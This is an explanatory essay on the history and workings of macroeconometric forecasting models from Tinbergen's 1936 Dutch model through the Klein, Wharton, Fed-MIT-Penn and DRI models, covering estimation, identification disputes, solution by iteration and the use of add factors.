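# Macroeconomic forecasting models from the 1940s to the 1970s and why they lost favour after the oil shocks

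## What the models were and where they came from

A macroeconometric model is a system of equations that describes a national economy, with coefficients that economists estimate from past data. One equation might give household spending as a share of income, another the rise in wages when jobs are plentiful, and a computer solves them together. Lawrence Klein, the American economist who did most to establish the method, wanted the coefficients to come "from actual observations of the working of the economy" at a time when most economic theory contained no measured numbers. Juan Acosta and Erich Pinzón-Fuchs quote the phrase in an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), which sponsored one of the largest models.

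Economists built macroeconomic forecasting models from the late 1930s onward, and by the early 1970s governments, central banks and firms on both sides of the Atlantic were using them. These users wanted to forecast output, prices and unemployment over the next year or two, and to know what would happen if Congress cut income tax or the central bank raised interest rates. Extending past trends can produce a rough forecast, but predicting the effects of a tax cut requires some account of how it changes household spending and therefore production and jobs. Andrea Pescatori and Saeed Zaman, in the Cleveland Fed's *Macroeconomic Models, Forecasting, and Policymaking* (2011), attribute central banks' long investment in models to this need for policy guidance.

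### GNP, prices and the Keynesian core

The models used data from the national accounts, a government's statistical record of what a country produces, earns and spends. The main total in these accounts at the time was gross national product (GNP), which Vipin Arora (2026), director of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), defines as the total value of the goods and services a country produces, at home and abroad. (Gross domestic product, now the more familiar measure, counts only what is produced within the country's borders.) Statisticians can calculate GNP from spending by adding household consumption, government purchases, exports minus imports, and investment in buildings, machines and inventories.

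Nominal GNP, measured in current dollars, rises when a country produces more and also when prices rise. To separate the two, statisticians revalue output at the prices of one fixed year and call the result real GNP. Nominal GNP divided by real GNP gives the GNP deflator, a price index for everything the country produces. If nominal GNP grows by 9 percent and real GNP by 3 percent, the deflator rises by a little under 6 percent. Fromm and Klein (1976), in *The NBER/NSF Model Comparison Seminar*, pointed out that any two of these series determine the third. A forecast that is too high on output and too low on prices can therefore be nearly right on nominal GNP, which makes it look more accurate than it was.

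Most of the models took their theory from John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936. Keynes argued that in the short run firms produce what customers are willing to buy, so total spending determines output. Output in turn generates income, and people spend part of that income, which raises output again. A toy model with two equations shows the mechanism:

C = 100 + 0.6Y

Y = C + I + G

Here C is consumption, Y is output (and also income), I is investment and G is government spending. The consumption equation is a structural equation, meaning that it describes one kind of behaviour: households spend 60 cents of each extra dollar. The other line is an identity, true by definition. C and Y are endogenous variables, which the model itself determines. I and G are exogenous variables, which the user feeds in from outside. Putting the first equation into the second and solving for Y gives

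Y = 2.5 × (100 + I + G)

This solved version is the reduced form. With investment and government spending both at 200, output is 1,250. If the government spends 10 more, output rises by 25. The first 10 becomes somebody's income, 6 of it is spent on consumption and becomes income again, then 3.6, and so on. The multiplier is the ratio of 25 to 10, or 2.5. Taxes, imports and higher interest rates reduce the extra spending in each round, so a realistic model has to include them.

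The toy model has no prices and no limit on how much firms can produce. Working models added equations for wages, prices, capacity and investment, but they kept the same core, in which spending depends on income and production depends on spending. Of the eleven American models that Fromm and Klein compared, only a very small one at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis lacked this core.

### Forecasts before the event, simulations after it

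Model-builders choose which variables to treat as exogenous, and that choice matters a great deal for the 1970s. The 1969 version of the Wharton model, from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, treated both government spending and import prices as exogenous (Haitovsky, Treyz and Su 1974, *Description of the Models*). It had no equation to explain why foreign goods might become more expensive, so forecasters had to supply their own guess for import prices.

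A forecaster makes an ex ante forecast before the event, using guesses for the exogenous (outside) variables. Anyone forecasting 1974 in the summer of 1973 had to assume a price for imported oil, and almost any reasonable figure would have been far too low. An ex post simulation is a run of the model after the event, using the actual values of the exogenous variables. Saul Hymans, who ran the University of Michigan's model in the 1970s, separates "input errors", which come from wrong assumptions about exogenous variables, from "model errors", which arise because the equations are only approximate. An ex post simulation removes the input errors. If it tracks 1974 well, the guess about oil caused the forecast's error; if it still misses badly, the equations are suspect. The two kinds of error can also offset each other, so a good published forecast is weak evidence for the model behind it.

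For the person who had to set a budget in 1973, of course, only the ex ante forecast existed.

### From Tinbergen to Project LINK

Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist with a doctorate in physics, built the first model of a whole national economy. In 1936 the Dutch association of economists and statisticians asked him whether the country could recover from the Depression, with or without government action, if its exports did not improve. Registered unemployment had risen from 2.8 percent in 1929 to 17.4 percent, according to *The History of Dutch Macroeconomic Modelling (1936-1986)* (Barten, 1990). Tinbergen answered with a model of 24 linear equations. Fifteen described how households, firms and wages reacted to events, and the rest were definitions. The model took world trade and import prices as given. Tinbergen and an assistant estimated most of the coefficients from eleven yearly observations,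 using paper, pencil and a slide rule.

Barten also noticed that once wages and prices stopped changing, the wage equation held employment at a single level, whatever the government did. This was awkward for a model meant to help choose an employment policy. Tinbergen seems to have missed this at first, but he replaced the equation a year later.

From 1936 to 1938 Tinbergen worked in Geneva for the League of Nations, which wanted to know what caused business cycles. There he built the first model of the US economy, published in 1939, which had 48 equations according to The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics. Other economists met it with "bewilderment and dismay", writes Ehrenfreund (2022) in *Laws and Models at the League of Nations*. Keynes, whose theory later models would borrow, wrote a hostile review. Critics also doubted that the estimated relations were "autonomous", meaning that they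 would stay the same when the economy around them changed. Hendry (2020), in *A Short History of Macro-econometric Modelling*, treats the Chicago economist Robert Lucas's critique in the 1970s as a revival of this argument.

In 1943 Jacob Marschak, a friend of Tinbergen's, became research director of the Cowles Commission, an institute for econometrics at the University of Chicago. Marschak took Keynes's criticism seriously and thought that a better model could answer it. At a conference in 1944 he told Klein, who was finishing a doctorate on Keynes at MIT, that the country needed "a new Tinbergen model" (Bjerkholt 2014, *Lawrence R. Klein 1920–2013*). Klein joined Cowles that November and had a first version working about a year later. He published three models in 1950. Two were mainly for teaching and for trying out methods, and the third, with 16 equations, was his main model.

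Klein's main task at this stage, like Tinbergen's, was to explain past business cycles rather than to forecast, and by his own account the model did not explain them very well. Bjerkholt finds no properly conducted forecasts by Klein before about 1953, apart from a trial run on post-war employment in 1945. By then Klein was at the University of Michigan, where he and his student Arthur Goldberger built the 20-equation Klein–Goldberger model of 1955. Klein had already left for Oxford in 1954, driven out by McCarthyism (Pinzón-Fuchs 2016, *The making of a macroeconometrician*). He built a model of the United Kingdom there and returned to the United States in 1958 to take a post at the University of Pennsylvania.

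Models became much larger in the early 1960s, when a committee of the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) brought together more than twenty researchers under Lawrence Klein and James Duesenberry of Harvard. Teams of one to three specialists each modelled a sector of the economy, then met for weeks in the summer at Dartmouth College to combine their work. The committee wanted enough detail to include the policy tools that officials used, such as the personal income tax and bank reserve requirements. In 1963 the project moved to the Brookings Institution in Washington, where it grew further.

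Several other models followed within a decade. The Wharton group began regular forecasts in 1963. From 1966 to 1970, Federal Reserve staff worked with academics led by Franco Modigliani of MIT and Albert Ando of the University of Pennsylvania on the Fed-MIT-Penn model, chiefly to learn how monetary policy affects the rest of the economy. *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019) covers the model's history. Otto Eckstein and colleagues built a very large model at Data Resources Inc. (DRI), a company that sold forecasts. In Britain, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, the London Business School and the Treasury each had a model. Project LINK, which Klein helped to start in the 1960s, combined national models into a model of the world economy.

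| Model | Date | Equations | Source for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinbergen, Netherlands | 1936 | 24 | Barten |
| Tinbergen, United States | 1939 | 48 | The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics |
| Klein, Model III | 1950 | 16 | SSRC |
| Klein–Goldberger | 1955 | 20 | SSRC |
| SSRC model, later Brookings | 1961–63 | over 100 | SSRC |
| Wharton | 1967 | 76, of which 29 identities | Haitovsky and colleagues |
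| Fed-MIT-Penn, first version | 1970 | about 60, behavioural only | Cleveland Fed |
| DRI | 1974 | 200 or more | Fromm and Klein |

The counts are only roughly comparable, since some include identities and others leave them out. Size is also a poor guide to quality. Klein's 1950 model was a third the size of Tinbergen's American one, but Klein and his colleagues at Cowles considered it more advanced because it had clearer theory and better statistics.

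### What made them possible

Tinbergen lacked most of the figures that later modellers relied on. His Dutch model has no GNP, government consumption, taxes or direct measure of investment, so he inferred investment from imports of machinery and materials. Simon Kuznets developed the first set of US national income statistics in the 1930s in response to the Depression, and war planning then led to estimates of GNP by type of spending, according to BEA's *GDP Timeline 75th Anniversary* (2021).

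Wartime planners used the new measure to work out what the United States would have to give up for defence. President Roosevelt proposed to spend $56 billion on defence in 1943, compared with $1.6 billion in 1940. The first GNP estimate, of January 1942, suggested that the budget was feasible if production of consumer durables fell by 70 percent, business investment by 80 percent and basic consumer goods by only 4 percent. The figures are in the College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three*. In Britain, James Meade and Richard Stone drew up accounts during the war, partly because Keynes wanted to know what resources the country had for fighting it. The accounts also suited Keynesian models, which need national output split into consumption, investment and government purchases. The supply of data grew quickly once statisticians began to produce the accounts quarterly. The Wharton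 group estimated its 1967 model from 68 quarterly observations, whereas Tinbergen had eleven annual ones.

In the early 1940s, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo showed how to treat an economy's equations as one system subject to random disturbances. The Cowles group used his work to develop statistical methods for estimating those equations.

The arithmetic remained an obstacle for longer. Hendry cites an estimate from 1929 that a single regression with four variables and thirty data points took about eight hours by hand. At that rate, a model with a hundred equations would have taken a roomful of clerks weeks, and they would have had to redo the work whenever someone changed a definition. Computers removed this obstacle. In 1959 Irma and Frank Adelman ran the Klein–Goldberger model on an IBM 650 and found that random shocks made it produce ups and downs much like those of the actual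 American business cycle. For the SSRC model, a team at the University of Wisconsin wrote a program, SIMULATE, to do both the estimation and the simulation.

Governments that had taken on responsibility for employment wanted the models' results. The US Employment Act of 1946 committed Washington to promoting "maximum employment, production, and purchasing power", and the SSRC committee grew out of a wish to understand the recessions of 1953–54 and 1957–58. American officials were slow to adopt the models. As late as 1963 the committee held a conference to persuade them that models were useful, with France, Japan and the Netherlands as examples. The Dutch Central Planning Bureau had been using one since 1953. Hendry dates the real era of big models from the Kennedy administration's fiscal stimulus of the early 1960s, whose effects the modellers had predicted well.

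### The common story of their fall

In late 1973 Arab oil producers cut supplies, and the price of crude roughly quadrupled within months. It more than doubled again after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Both times inflation and unemployment rose together, a combination known as stagflation, which people did not expect if they had learned the simple version of Keynesian economics. In the account that most economists learned, the models failed to forecast stagflation, Lucas and others explained why they were bound to fail, and the profession abandoned them for models derived from the optimising choices of households and firms. Pescatori and Zaman give a version of this account, in which the decade's failures destroyed faith in both Keynesian theory and the models that were its "operative arm".

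Boumans and Duarte (2019), in *The History of Macroeconometric Modeling*, call this the standard narrative and doubt much of it. One of their reasons is that Lucas's critique, though published in 1976, was already circulating widely in 1973, so it can hardly have begun as a response to stagflation caused by oil. It is also doubtful that the models were abandoned. In 2014 the Federal Reserve published the equations of its main model, a descendant of Fed-MIT-Penn with about 380 equations, according to the Richmond Fed's *Computer Models at the Fed*. Many academic economists were surprised to learn that anybody still used such a model.

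The claim that the oil shocks refuted the models needs evidence that the equations went wrong even with the correct oil price. Large forecast errors in 1974 would not be enough, because a sound model also gives a bad forecast when the forecaster enters the wrong oil price.

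## How the equations were specified and estimated

Builders of a macroeconometric model wrote its equations one at a time. For each equation, they started from a theory of how households, firms or banks behave, picked the variables that seemed to matter, decided how far back in time the effects reached, and estimated the coefficients from past data. Then they joined the equations to the accounting identities and solved them all together. Mistakes at any of these stages are model errors, which would remain even if the forecaster's assumptions about oil were correct.

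### From a theory to an equation

Consumption is the usual place to start, because it is the largest part of spending and Keynes had already tied it to income. In *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, a hostile 1978 assessment of the models, Lucas and Sargent noted that the *General Theory* was rich in simple relations of this kind, each with only a few variables. The demand for money, for instance, depended only on income and an interest rate. This simplicity made the theory easy to turn into equations. Modigliani later complicated the consumption equation by arguing that households plan their spending over a lifetime, so their wealth matters as well as this year's income.

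Spending also takes time to adjust. Modellers often allowed for this by adding last period's consumption to the equation:

C(t) = 20 + 0.5Y(t) + 0.3C(t−1)

Here t marks the period, a quarter or a year. Last period's consumption itself depended on last period's income and on consumption the period before that, so this one extra term makes consumption depend on all past income. A single extra dollar of income raises consumption by 50 cents at once, by 15 cents in the next period and by 4.5 cents in the one after. If the extra dollar arrives every period, consumption ends up about 71 cents higher. Economists call this pattern a distributed lag. It let modellers estimate one coefficient instead of a dozen. They also used distributed lags to represent expectations. Investment depends on what firms expect about future costs and taxes, but nobody had measured those expectations, so modellers used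 weighted averages of past values instead.

No such equation fits the data exactly, so each has an error term, u(t), for everything else that affects consumption. The simplest way to estimate the coefficients is ordinary least squares, which finds the values that minimise the sum of the squared errors over the past data.

Christ (1951), in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, admitted that modellers tended to choose a model after looking at the data, although in principle the theory comes first. He was revising Klein's 16-equation model because a colleague's test on 1946 and 1947 had rejected several of its equations. Searching through the data makes the estimates look more precise than they are, because the usual formula for the margin of error assumes that the modeller fixed every feature of the equation in advance. The Cowles monographs on estimation did not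 help with this, since they assumed, as Hendry points out, that the modeller already knew the correct model. Kling, in *Ray Fair on Macroeconometrics*, dismisses the models altogether, mainly because modellers habitually tried dozens of specifications before settling on one. That goes too far. A close fit to the years used for estimation is poor evidence that an equation is right, but a modeller can still test the equation on years that played no part in choosing it, as Christ did with 1948.

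### Solving a small model

To complete the model, add the identity Y = C + I + G, with investment and government spending exogenous. Putting the consumption equation into the identity gives

Y(t) = 20 + 0.5Y(t) + 0.3C(t−1) + I(t) + G(t)

Moving 0.5Y(t) to the left-hand side and doubling everything produces the reduced form for output, and subtracting I and G from it produces the one for consumption:

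Y(t) = 40 + 0.6C(t−1) + 2[I(t) + G(t)]

C(t) = 40 + 0.6C(t−1) + [I(t) + G(t)]

If investment and government spending are both 200, the economy settles at consumption of 1,100 and output of 1,500. If the government then spends 10 more in every period, output rises by 2 × 10 = 20 in the first period, since the previous period's consumption has not changed. Of that, 10 is the government's own spending and 10 is extra consumption. In the second period, the first period's extra consumption adds 0.6 × 10 = 6, so output is 26 higher than it would have been.

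| Period | Extra consumption one period earlier | Extra output | Extra consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 29.6 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 31.8 | 21.8 |
| In the end | 25 | 35 | 25 |

Extra consumption stops changing when it equals 0.6 times itself plus 10, which makes it 25, and output is then 35 higher. The multiplier is 2 in the first period and 3.5 in the long run, so a multiplier from a model with lags means little without a stated period.

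Real models had the same form with many more variables. In the notation of Lucas and Sargent, slightly simplified, the structural form is

A0·y(t) + A1·y(t−1) + … = B0·x(t) + B1·x(t−1) + … + e(t)

where y is the list of endogenous variables, x the list of exogenous ones and e the list of error terms. The A's and B's are tables of coefficients (matrices), with one row for each equation. Because A0 links the endogenous variables of the same period to each other, nobody can read a forecast straight off these equations. Multiplying through by the inverse of A0, which is the matrix version of dividing by 1 − 0.5 in the small model, gives the reduced form:

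y(t) = P1·y(t−1) + … + Q0·x(t) + Q1·x(t−1) + … + v(t)

In the reduced form, each endogenous variable depends only on past values, exogenous variables and an error. That error combines the errors from all the structural equations, so an unexpected change in consumption also affects the equations for imports, employment and every other endogenous variable. Forecasters need the reduced form. The structural form separates the behaviour of households from that of firms or the tax office, so that an economist can change one part and work out the consequences.

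### Joining the pieces

Equations that each look sound can form an unstable model when combined. Suppose the coefficient on last period's consumption were 0.6 instead of 0.3. The consumption equation would look unremarkable by itself, since steady income would still lead to steady spending. In the full model, however, each period's extra consumption would be 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 times that of the period before, plus the effect of government spending, and output would grow without limit.

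Backhouse and Cherrier describe how graduate students on the Fed-MIT-Penn team each took a topic, worked on it for months in relative isolation, and came back with a block of equations. They used different data and estimation methods. To test whether the blocks worked together, the team ran the model forward for up to 38 quarters, feeding each quarter's results into the next, and the results often exploded. The team regarded a 32-quarter run that stayed fairly close to the actual data as a major achievement. In December 1967 Ando reported to Modigliani that a series of runs had not exploded, but the model then had no labour market, wages, prices or mortgages, and Ando had left out the equation for rents because it was so poor.

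The runs also changed the equations. In March 1968 Frank de Leeuw, who led the work at the Federal Reserve, told Ando that the model's errors shrank if consumption depended less on current income and more on past income. Modigliani was surprised to find that current income had dropped out completely. It had been included because households put part of any windfall into cars and other durable goods, and he still thought that reasonable.

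Suppose that consumption in the small model depends on current income with a coefficient of 0.3 and on last period's income with a coefficient of 0.2, instead of on current income alone with a coefficient of 0.5. The long-run multiplier is still 3.5, but a rise of 10 in government spending now raises output by only about 14 in the first period, instead of 20. A central bank estimating the effect of a tax cut within the year would have got a noticeably different answer. De Leeuw based the change on simulation errors rather than on a theory of households.

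### Why least squares gives the wrong answer

In 1943 Haavelmo described a flaw in ordinary least squares that arises when variables determine each other. Suppose that households in the small model spend 10 more for a reason unrelated to their income. Through the multiplier, output and consumption both rise by 20 in that period. A statistician who looks only at the figures sees consumption rising by a dollar for every dollar of income. If the government spends 10 more instead, output rises by 20 and consumption by 10, which is the true ratio of 50 cents to the dollar.

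Past data contain both kinds of movement, and least squares averages them. If the household surprises have a quarter of the variance of investment and government spending, and neither is related to earlier consumption, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The first-period multiplier is then 2.5 instead of 2. More data would not correct this, because the estimate converges to 0.6. Economists call this error simultaneity bias, or Haavelmo bias. Chipman (2015), in *Haavelmo’s Contributions to Simultaneous-Equations Estimation*, notes that Haavelmo went on to estimate this coefficient, the Keynesian propensity to consume.

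The remedy is to use only the movements in income that come from outside the household sector. Regressing output on I + G, allowing for past consumption, gives a coefficient of 2, and doing the same for consumption gives 1. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.5, the right answer. Tinbergen had used this method, indirect least squares, in 1930 to separate supply from demand. The method becomes awkward when there are more outside variables than the equation needs, because investment and government spending then give different estimates of the same coefficient in a finite sample.

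Haavelmo proposed maximum likelihood, which chooses the coefficients of all the equations together to make the observed data as probable as possible. For all but small models, this was too much work to do with hand calculators. Researchers at the Cowles Commission therefore developed limited-information maximum likelihood, which estimates one equation at a time. *The First Fifty Years of Modern Econometrics* (Gilbert and Qin, 2005) reports that the idea came from a letter the statistician M. A. Girshick sent to the Commission in 1945, and that T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin published the finished method in 1949.

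In the small model, the method amounts to trying different values for the coefficient on income. If the trial value is 0.2, C − 0.2Y still rises and falls with investment and government spending. If it is 0.5, C − 0.5Y no longer moves with them. The method picks the value at which the variables excluded from the equation explain as little as possible of what remains after the income term is subtracted. It requires a list of the exogenous and past variables in the rest of the model, but not the equations in which they appear.

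Klein and Goldberger estimated their 1955 model by the limited-information method. Within a few years opinion was divided, and in 1960 *Econometrica* (volume 28, issue 4) carried a symposium on simultaneous-equation estimation subtitled "Any Verdict Yet?" Gilbert and Qin write that by the late 1960s opinion had moved back towards methods based on least squares. There were good practical reasons for this. In theory the bias would vanish in a large sample, but with only twenty or thirty years of data the limited-information estimates could be so scattered that a slightly biased method came closer on average. The method also has to relate income to every exogenous and past variable in the model, which is impossible if there are more variables than observations. The Wharton group had 68 quarters of data, and one version of the Fed-MIT-Penn model had over 90 exogenous variables. Two-stage least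 squares, a simpler correction from the 1950s that many modellers adopted, has the same problem unless the modeller drops some of the variables.

Speed also mattered because modellers constantly revised their equations. Merging and re-estimating the two versions of the Fed-MIT-Penn model could already take two to three months.

### The identification problem

In 1914 the American economist Henry Moore regressed the prices of some producer goods on the quantities sold, found that the two rose together, and announced a new type of demand curve. Other economists replied that he had much more likely found a supply curve. Price and quantity data record the points where supply and demand meet, so the data alone cannot show which curve moved. If the weather shifts only supply, the points trace out the demand curve, but the economist has to know beforehand that the weather doesn't affect demand.

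Macroeconomic models have the same difficulty. Suppose that the consumption equation in the small model were this one instead:

C(t) = 32 + 0.2Y(t) + 0.48C(t−1) + 0.6[I(t) + G(t)]

Households now respond weakly to income and strongly to spending by firms and the government, perhaps because they take that spending as a sign of good times. Combining this equation with Y = C + I + G gives the same reduced form as before, so the two models fit the past equally well and make the same forecasts, and no amount of data can show which is right. The same is true of a model with any other coefficient on income, if the other coefficients are adjusted to match.

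The two models give different results if the government introduces an income tax of 20 percent. In the original model, an extra 10 of government spending then raises output by 16.7 in the first period, because households spend half of their after-tax income. In the alternative model, it raises output by 19.0.

Economists say that an equation is identified if only one set of coefficients is compatible with the reduced form. Christ gives the counting rule that modellers used, known as the order condition. Count the endogenous variables in the equation and subtract one. The number of exogenous and past variables that appear elsewhere in the model but not in this equation must be at least that large. The original consumption equation contains two endogenous variables, C and Y, so it needs one absent variable, and it has two, I and G. The alternative has none. (The condition is necessary but not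 sufficient. A further test, the rank condition, checks that the absent variables really do move the endogenous ones independently.)

So the coefficient of 0.5 depends on an assumption, made before anyone looks at the data, that investment and government spending affect households only through income. Large models needed hundreds of assumptions like it. Modellers left most variables out of most equations, gave the error terms a simple form, and assumed many variables were exogenous. They usually had far more restrictions than the order condition required, but that did not show the restrictions were justified.

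### "Incredible" restrictions

Ta-Chung Liu's *Underidentification, Structural Estimation, and Forecasting* (1960) argued that the equations in existing models were probably not identified, because economic theory would put many more variables into each equation than the models did. Defenders of the standard method said that theory excluded enough variables from each equation to identify it. Liu thought that if the published coefficients looked reasonable, it was probably because the errors from the various omissions had cancelled out.

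Twenty years later Christopher Sims, then at the University of Minnesota, called Liu's paper a classic and made the case more fully. Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, wrote that the claims for identification in large models "cannot be taken seriously", and called the identification "incredible", meaning literally impossible to believe. Much of his argument is about the practice of writing equations one at a time. A household decides together how much to spend, how much to work, what house to live in and where to keep its savings, so in principle anything that affects one of these decisions affects the others. The models gave each decision its own equation with different variables. Sims could find no economic theory behind the differences, which came from the modeller's intuition about psychology. Leaving a variable out of an equation could be harmless in a study of consumption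 alone, but unreasonable when combined with fifty other omissions.

Expectations make exclusions even harder to defend. Americans who read about a frost in Brazil may buy coffee before the price goes up, so the temperature in Brazil can affect American demand, even though it seems to affect only supply and to have nothing to do with American tastes. Lucas and Sargent found the same weakness in almost all existing models, which treated expected inflation as a weighted average of past inflation, with weights adding up to one. This formula did not come from any principle of economic behaviour. It was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, in which inflation depended on many other things that a sensible worker or employer would have watched.

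The assumptions about error terms had even less justification. Modellers usually assumed that the error in one equation was unrelated to the errors in the others, and that it depended on its own past for a period or two at most. They treated last period's consumption as predetermined, meaning fixed before the current period begins. But if errors persist for a long time, last period's consumption is correlated with this period's error and is no longer suitable as a predetermined variable in estimation. Lucas and Sargent traced the assumptions to statistics textbooks whose methods came from agricultural experiments. Modellers could hardly derive better ones from economic theory, since the error is by definition the part that the theory does not explain. Sims added that modellers did not know the true lag lengths either, and that without this knowledge they could not count several past values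 of one variable as several separate restrictions.

The Fed-MIT-Penn model seemed to have plenty of exogenous variables, with over 90 of them when most equations contained no more than six or eight variables. Sims thought that many, perhaps most, were exogenous "by default". The modellers had treated farm prices, exports and the price of imported raw materials as exogenous because explaining them would have taken a great deal of work outside the model's main subject. They treated other variables, such as federal spending and the Federal Reserve's discount rate, as exogenous because officials set them.

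A variable that officials set is not necessarily exogenous in the sense that estimation requires. If the government spends more whenever households are about to spend less, its spending is correlated with the error in the consumption equation. If it offset every slump perfectly, output would stay flat, and a statistician would conclude that government spending had no effect. Sims had devised a test for exogeneity. If a variable is exogenous, its future values should add nothing to an equation that already includes its present and past values. Lucas and Sargent complained that model-builders did not use the test, and that some prominent ones denied it was useful. Leamer (1985), who had reservations about Sims's alternative, also found the choice of exogenous variables "whimsical".

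### The modellers' replies

*Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, a later survey of the subject, lists a 1961 paper by Franklin Fisher as the response to Liu. Fisher granted that an excluded variable rarely has exactly no effect, but showed that if the effect is small, the resulting error in the estimates is small too, so restrictions that are nearly true are good enough. This fairly answers the charge that the restrictions are not literally correct, but it helps less with Brazilian coffee, where the excluded variable might have a large effect.

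Ray Fair, who built a well-known model of the US economy, thinks identification is rarely a problem in practice. In a passage that Kling quotes, Fair asks why tax rates or last year's investment would be in the consumption equation once income is there. There is no reason to include them if households simply spend out of their pay. But households that look ahead can use tax rates to judge their future income, so the answer depends on how far ahead people look, which was the point in dispute.

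In his reply to Lucas and Sargent, which Backhouse and Cherrier recount, Ando agreed that modellers should spell out every assumption, check it against all the available evidence, and compare their equations for the whole economy with data on individual households and firms. But he argued that economic theory mostly describes equilibrium, while a real economy is always moving. Reducing that economy to a manageable number of equations takes "very complex and strong assumptions", and data on national totals are too few to test them all. Modellers therefore had to judge their approximations informally, with whatever evidence they could find. Ando added that the methods of Lucas and Sims rested on arbitrary assumptions of their own, which nobody could check directly.

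The last point has some force. Cooley and LeRoy (1985), in *Atheoretical macroeconometrics*, accepted that many of the old restrictions were spurious but criticised Sims's replacement, vector autoregressions, which forecast each variable from the past values of all of them. Still, Ando's defence is hard for an outsider to assess, because someone who doubts the model builders' informal judgement has no way to check a coefficient that rests on it. The letters about the consumption equation suggest that the critics had described the practice accurately.

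### What the dispute meant for forecasts

Neither side thought a model needed identified equations to forecast. The two consumption equations above give the same predictions as long as nothing in the structure changes. Lucas and Sargent called such forecasting a sophisticated form of extrapolation that requires no understanding of the economics, and Liu had concluded in 1960 that reduced forms estimated directly by least squares were likely to forecast best. The critics therefore objected mainly to using models to choose policy. Lucas and Sargent believed that a model without reliable structural coefficients had no value for that purpose. Lucas also argued that a change of policy alters the coefficients.

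Sims thought the large models were useful for forecasting and policy analysis despite the problems with their identification, and would not soon disappear. An economist needs the structural equations to predict the effect of a tax that has never existed. But if the tax already exists and has changed in the past for reasons unrelated to the economy, the economist can estimate its effect from the reduced form. Most of the questions officials used the models to answer were of this second type, about small further changes to a familiar policy instrument.

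False restrictions can even improve a forecast. An equation that includes dozens of candidate variables but is estimated on a short run of data will fit many chance patterns in the past and project them into the future. Leaving out most of the variables removes that noise, which may help the forecast more than omitting a variable with a small effect harms it. Sims (1982) wrote that such simplifications may be useful in a forecasting model, but they "do not represent a priori knowledge".

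If that is right, doubtful identification cannot by itself explain the poor forecasts of 1974. Most of the restrictions had been just as doubtful in the 1960s, when the models were forecasting well, and Liu had published the central objection thirteen years before the price of oil rose.

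## How a model was solved and turned into a published forecast

To produce a published forecast, forecasters entered new data each quarter, guessed the future values of the exogenous variables, and had a computer solve the model's equations. If they thought the results were wrong, they corrected some of the equations by hand and ran the model again. The forecasts for 1974 were also made this way, so their errors could have come from the forecasters as well as from the equations.

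### Data and assumptions

A forecasting round began when the government released its preliminary national accounts for the previous quarter. Forecasters had to start from these figures, although later revisions often changed them by a lot. By the time they made a forecast, the first quarter it covered was about half over, so they had a month or so of figures for unemployment and a few other variables.

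Model-builders seldom re-estimated the coefficients at this stage. Behravesh (1975), in *Forecasting the Economy with Mathematical Models*, reports that most commercial model-builders did so every three to five years because doing it more often was too expensive. Between re-estimations, new data changed the model's starting values but not its equations.

The forecasters next chose values for the exogenous variables. Budget documents were a fair guide to government spending over the coming year. Haitovsky, Treyz and Su calculated in *Comparisons of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1974) that the Wharton forecasters' guesses for this spending in the late 1960s were wrong by an average of $1.6 billion one quarter ahead and $3.1 billion four quarters ahead.

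### Solving the equations

The small model in the previous section is linear, so its solution can be written as a formula. Most working models were nonlinear. For example, spending in dollars is a quantity multiplied by a price, and the model had to determine both. Nonlinear models generally have no such formula, so the computer had to find the solution by successive approximation.

The usual procedure was Gauss-Seidel iteration. The computer starts with a guess for each unknown, works through the equations one at a time, always using the latest values, and repeats the process until the numbers stop changing. The small model shows how this works. If last period's consumption was 1,100 and investment and government spending add up to 410, its two equations are

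C = 350 + 0.5Y

Y = C + 410

Last period's output of 1,500 is a sensible first guess for Y. Putting it into the first equation gives consumption of 1,100, and putting that into the second gives output of 1,510, which becomes the guess for the next round.

| Round | C = 350 + 0.5Y | Y = C + 410 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100.0 | 1,510.0 |
| 2 | 1,105.0 | 1,515.0 |
| 3 | 1,107.5 | 1,517.5 |
| 8 | 1,109.9 | 1,519.9 |

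The exact solution is 1,110 and 1,520, and each round halves the remaining error. A programmer would set the computer to stop when the values changed by less than a small amount.

Whether the procedure reaches the solution depends on how the equations are arranged. Suppose the programmer uses the identity to find consumption, C = Y − 410, and the consumption equation to find output, Y = 2(C − 350). Starting from 1,500 again, output goes to 1,480, then 1,440, then 1,360, and the error doubles each time. The equations still have the same solution, but the procedure never reaches it. A nonlinear model can also have several solutions, and Haitovsky, Treyz and Su, in *Introduction and Summary* (1974), the opening chapter of the same book, warn that the procedure may settle on the wrong one.

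Once the computer had solved the model for one quarter, it used the results as the past values for the next. For the Fed-MIT-Penn model, Morris Norman wrote a program in 1967 that used Gauss-Seidel iteration and was faster than solving the model block by block. According to Backhouse and Cherrier, the University of Pennsylvania's computers were down for about a month that autumn during a switch to a new IBM system, and Ando's group had to travel to the Brookings Institution in Washington to work.

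### Add factors

Suppose that actual consumption has exceeded the value from the consumption equation for two quarters running, by 8 and then by 12. The forecaster may expect this to continue and add the average, 10, to the equation:

C = 360 + 0.5Y

This number is an add factor. Solving the model again gives consumption of 1,130 and output of 1,540, both 20 higher than before because the first-period multiplier is 2. A forecaster who wanted consumption to rise by only 10 would have to add 5.

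Wharton's mechanical rule was roughly to average the last two errors, and it applied the same correction to every quarter of the forecast. The Office of Business Economics (OBE), which ran another large model within the US Commerce Department, used a correction that faded. If half of a typical error persisted from one quarter to the next, the correction halved with each further quarter.

Other adjustments depended on knowledge of particular events. A dock strike holds imports down while it lasts and pushes them above normal afterwards, as importers catch up. The import equation could not predict a strike, but a forecaster who expected one could lower the equation's result in one quarter and raise it in the next. A change in tax law might also require a new coefficient in the tax equation. During the Arab oil embargo, forecasters estimated its effects on production and consumption by hand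 and adjusted their models to match.

Forecasters also used add factors to get a result they already believed. In an example from Haitovsky and colleagues, a model predicts 7 percent unemployment for a quarter, but the figure for the first month is 6 percent. The forecaster might subtract 0.8 points in the unemployment equation so that the forecast comes out near 6.1 percent after the rest of the model adjusts. The new forecast is probably better, but the improvement comes from the monthly figure.

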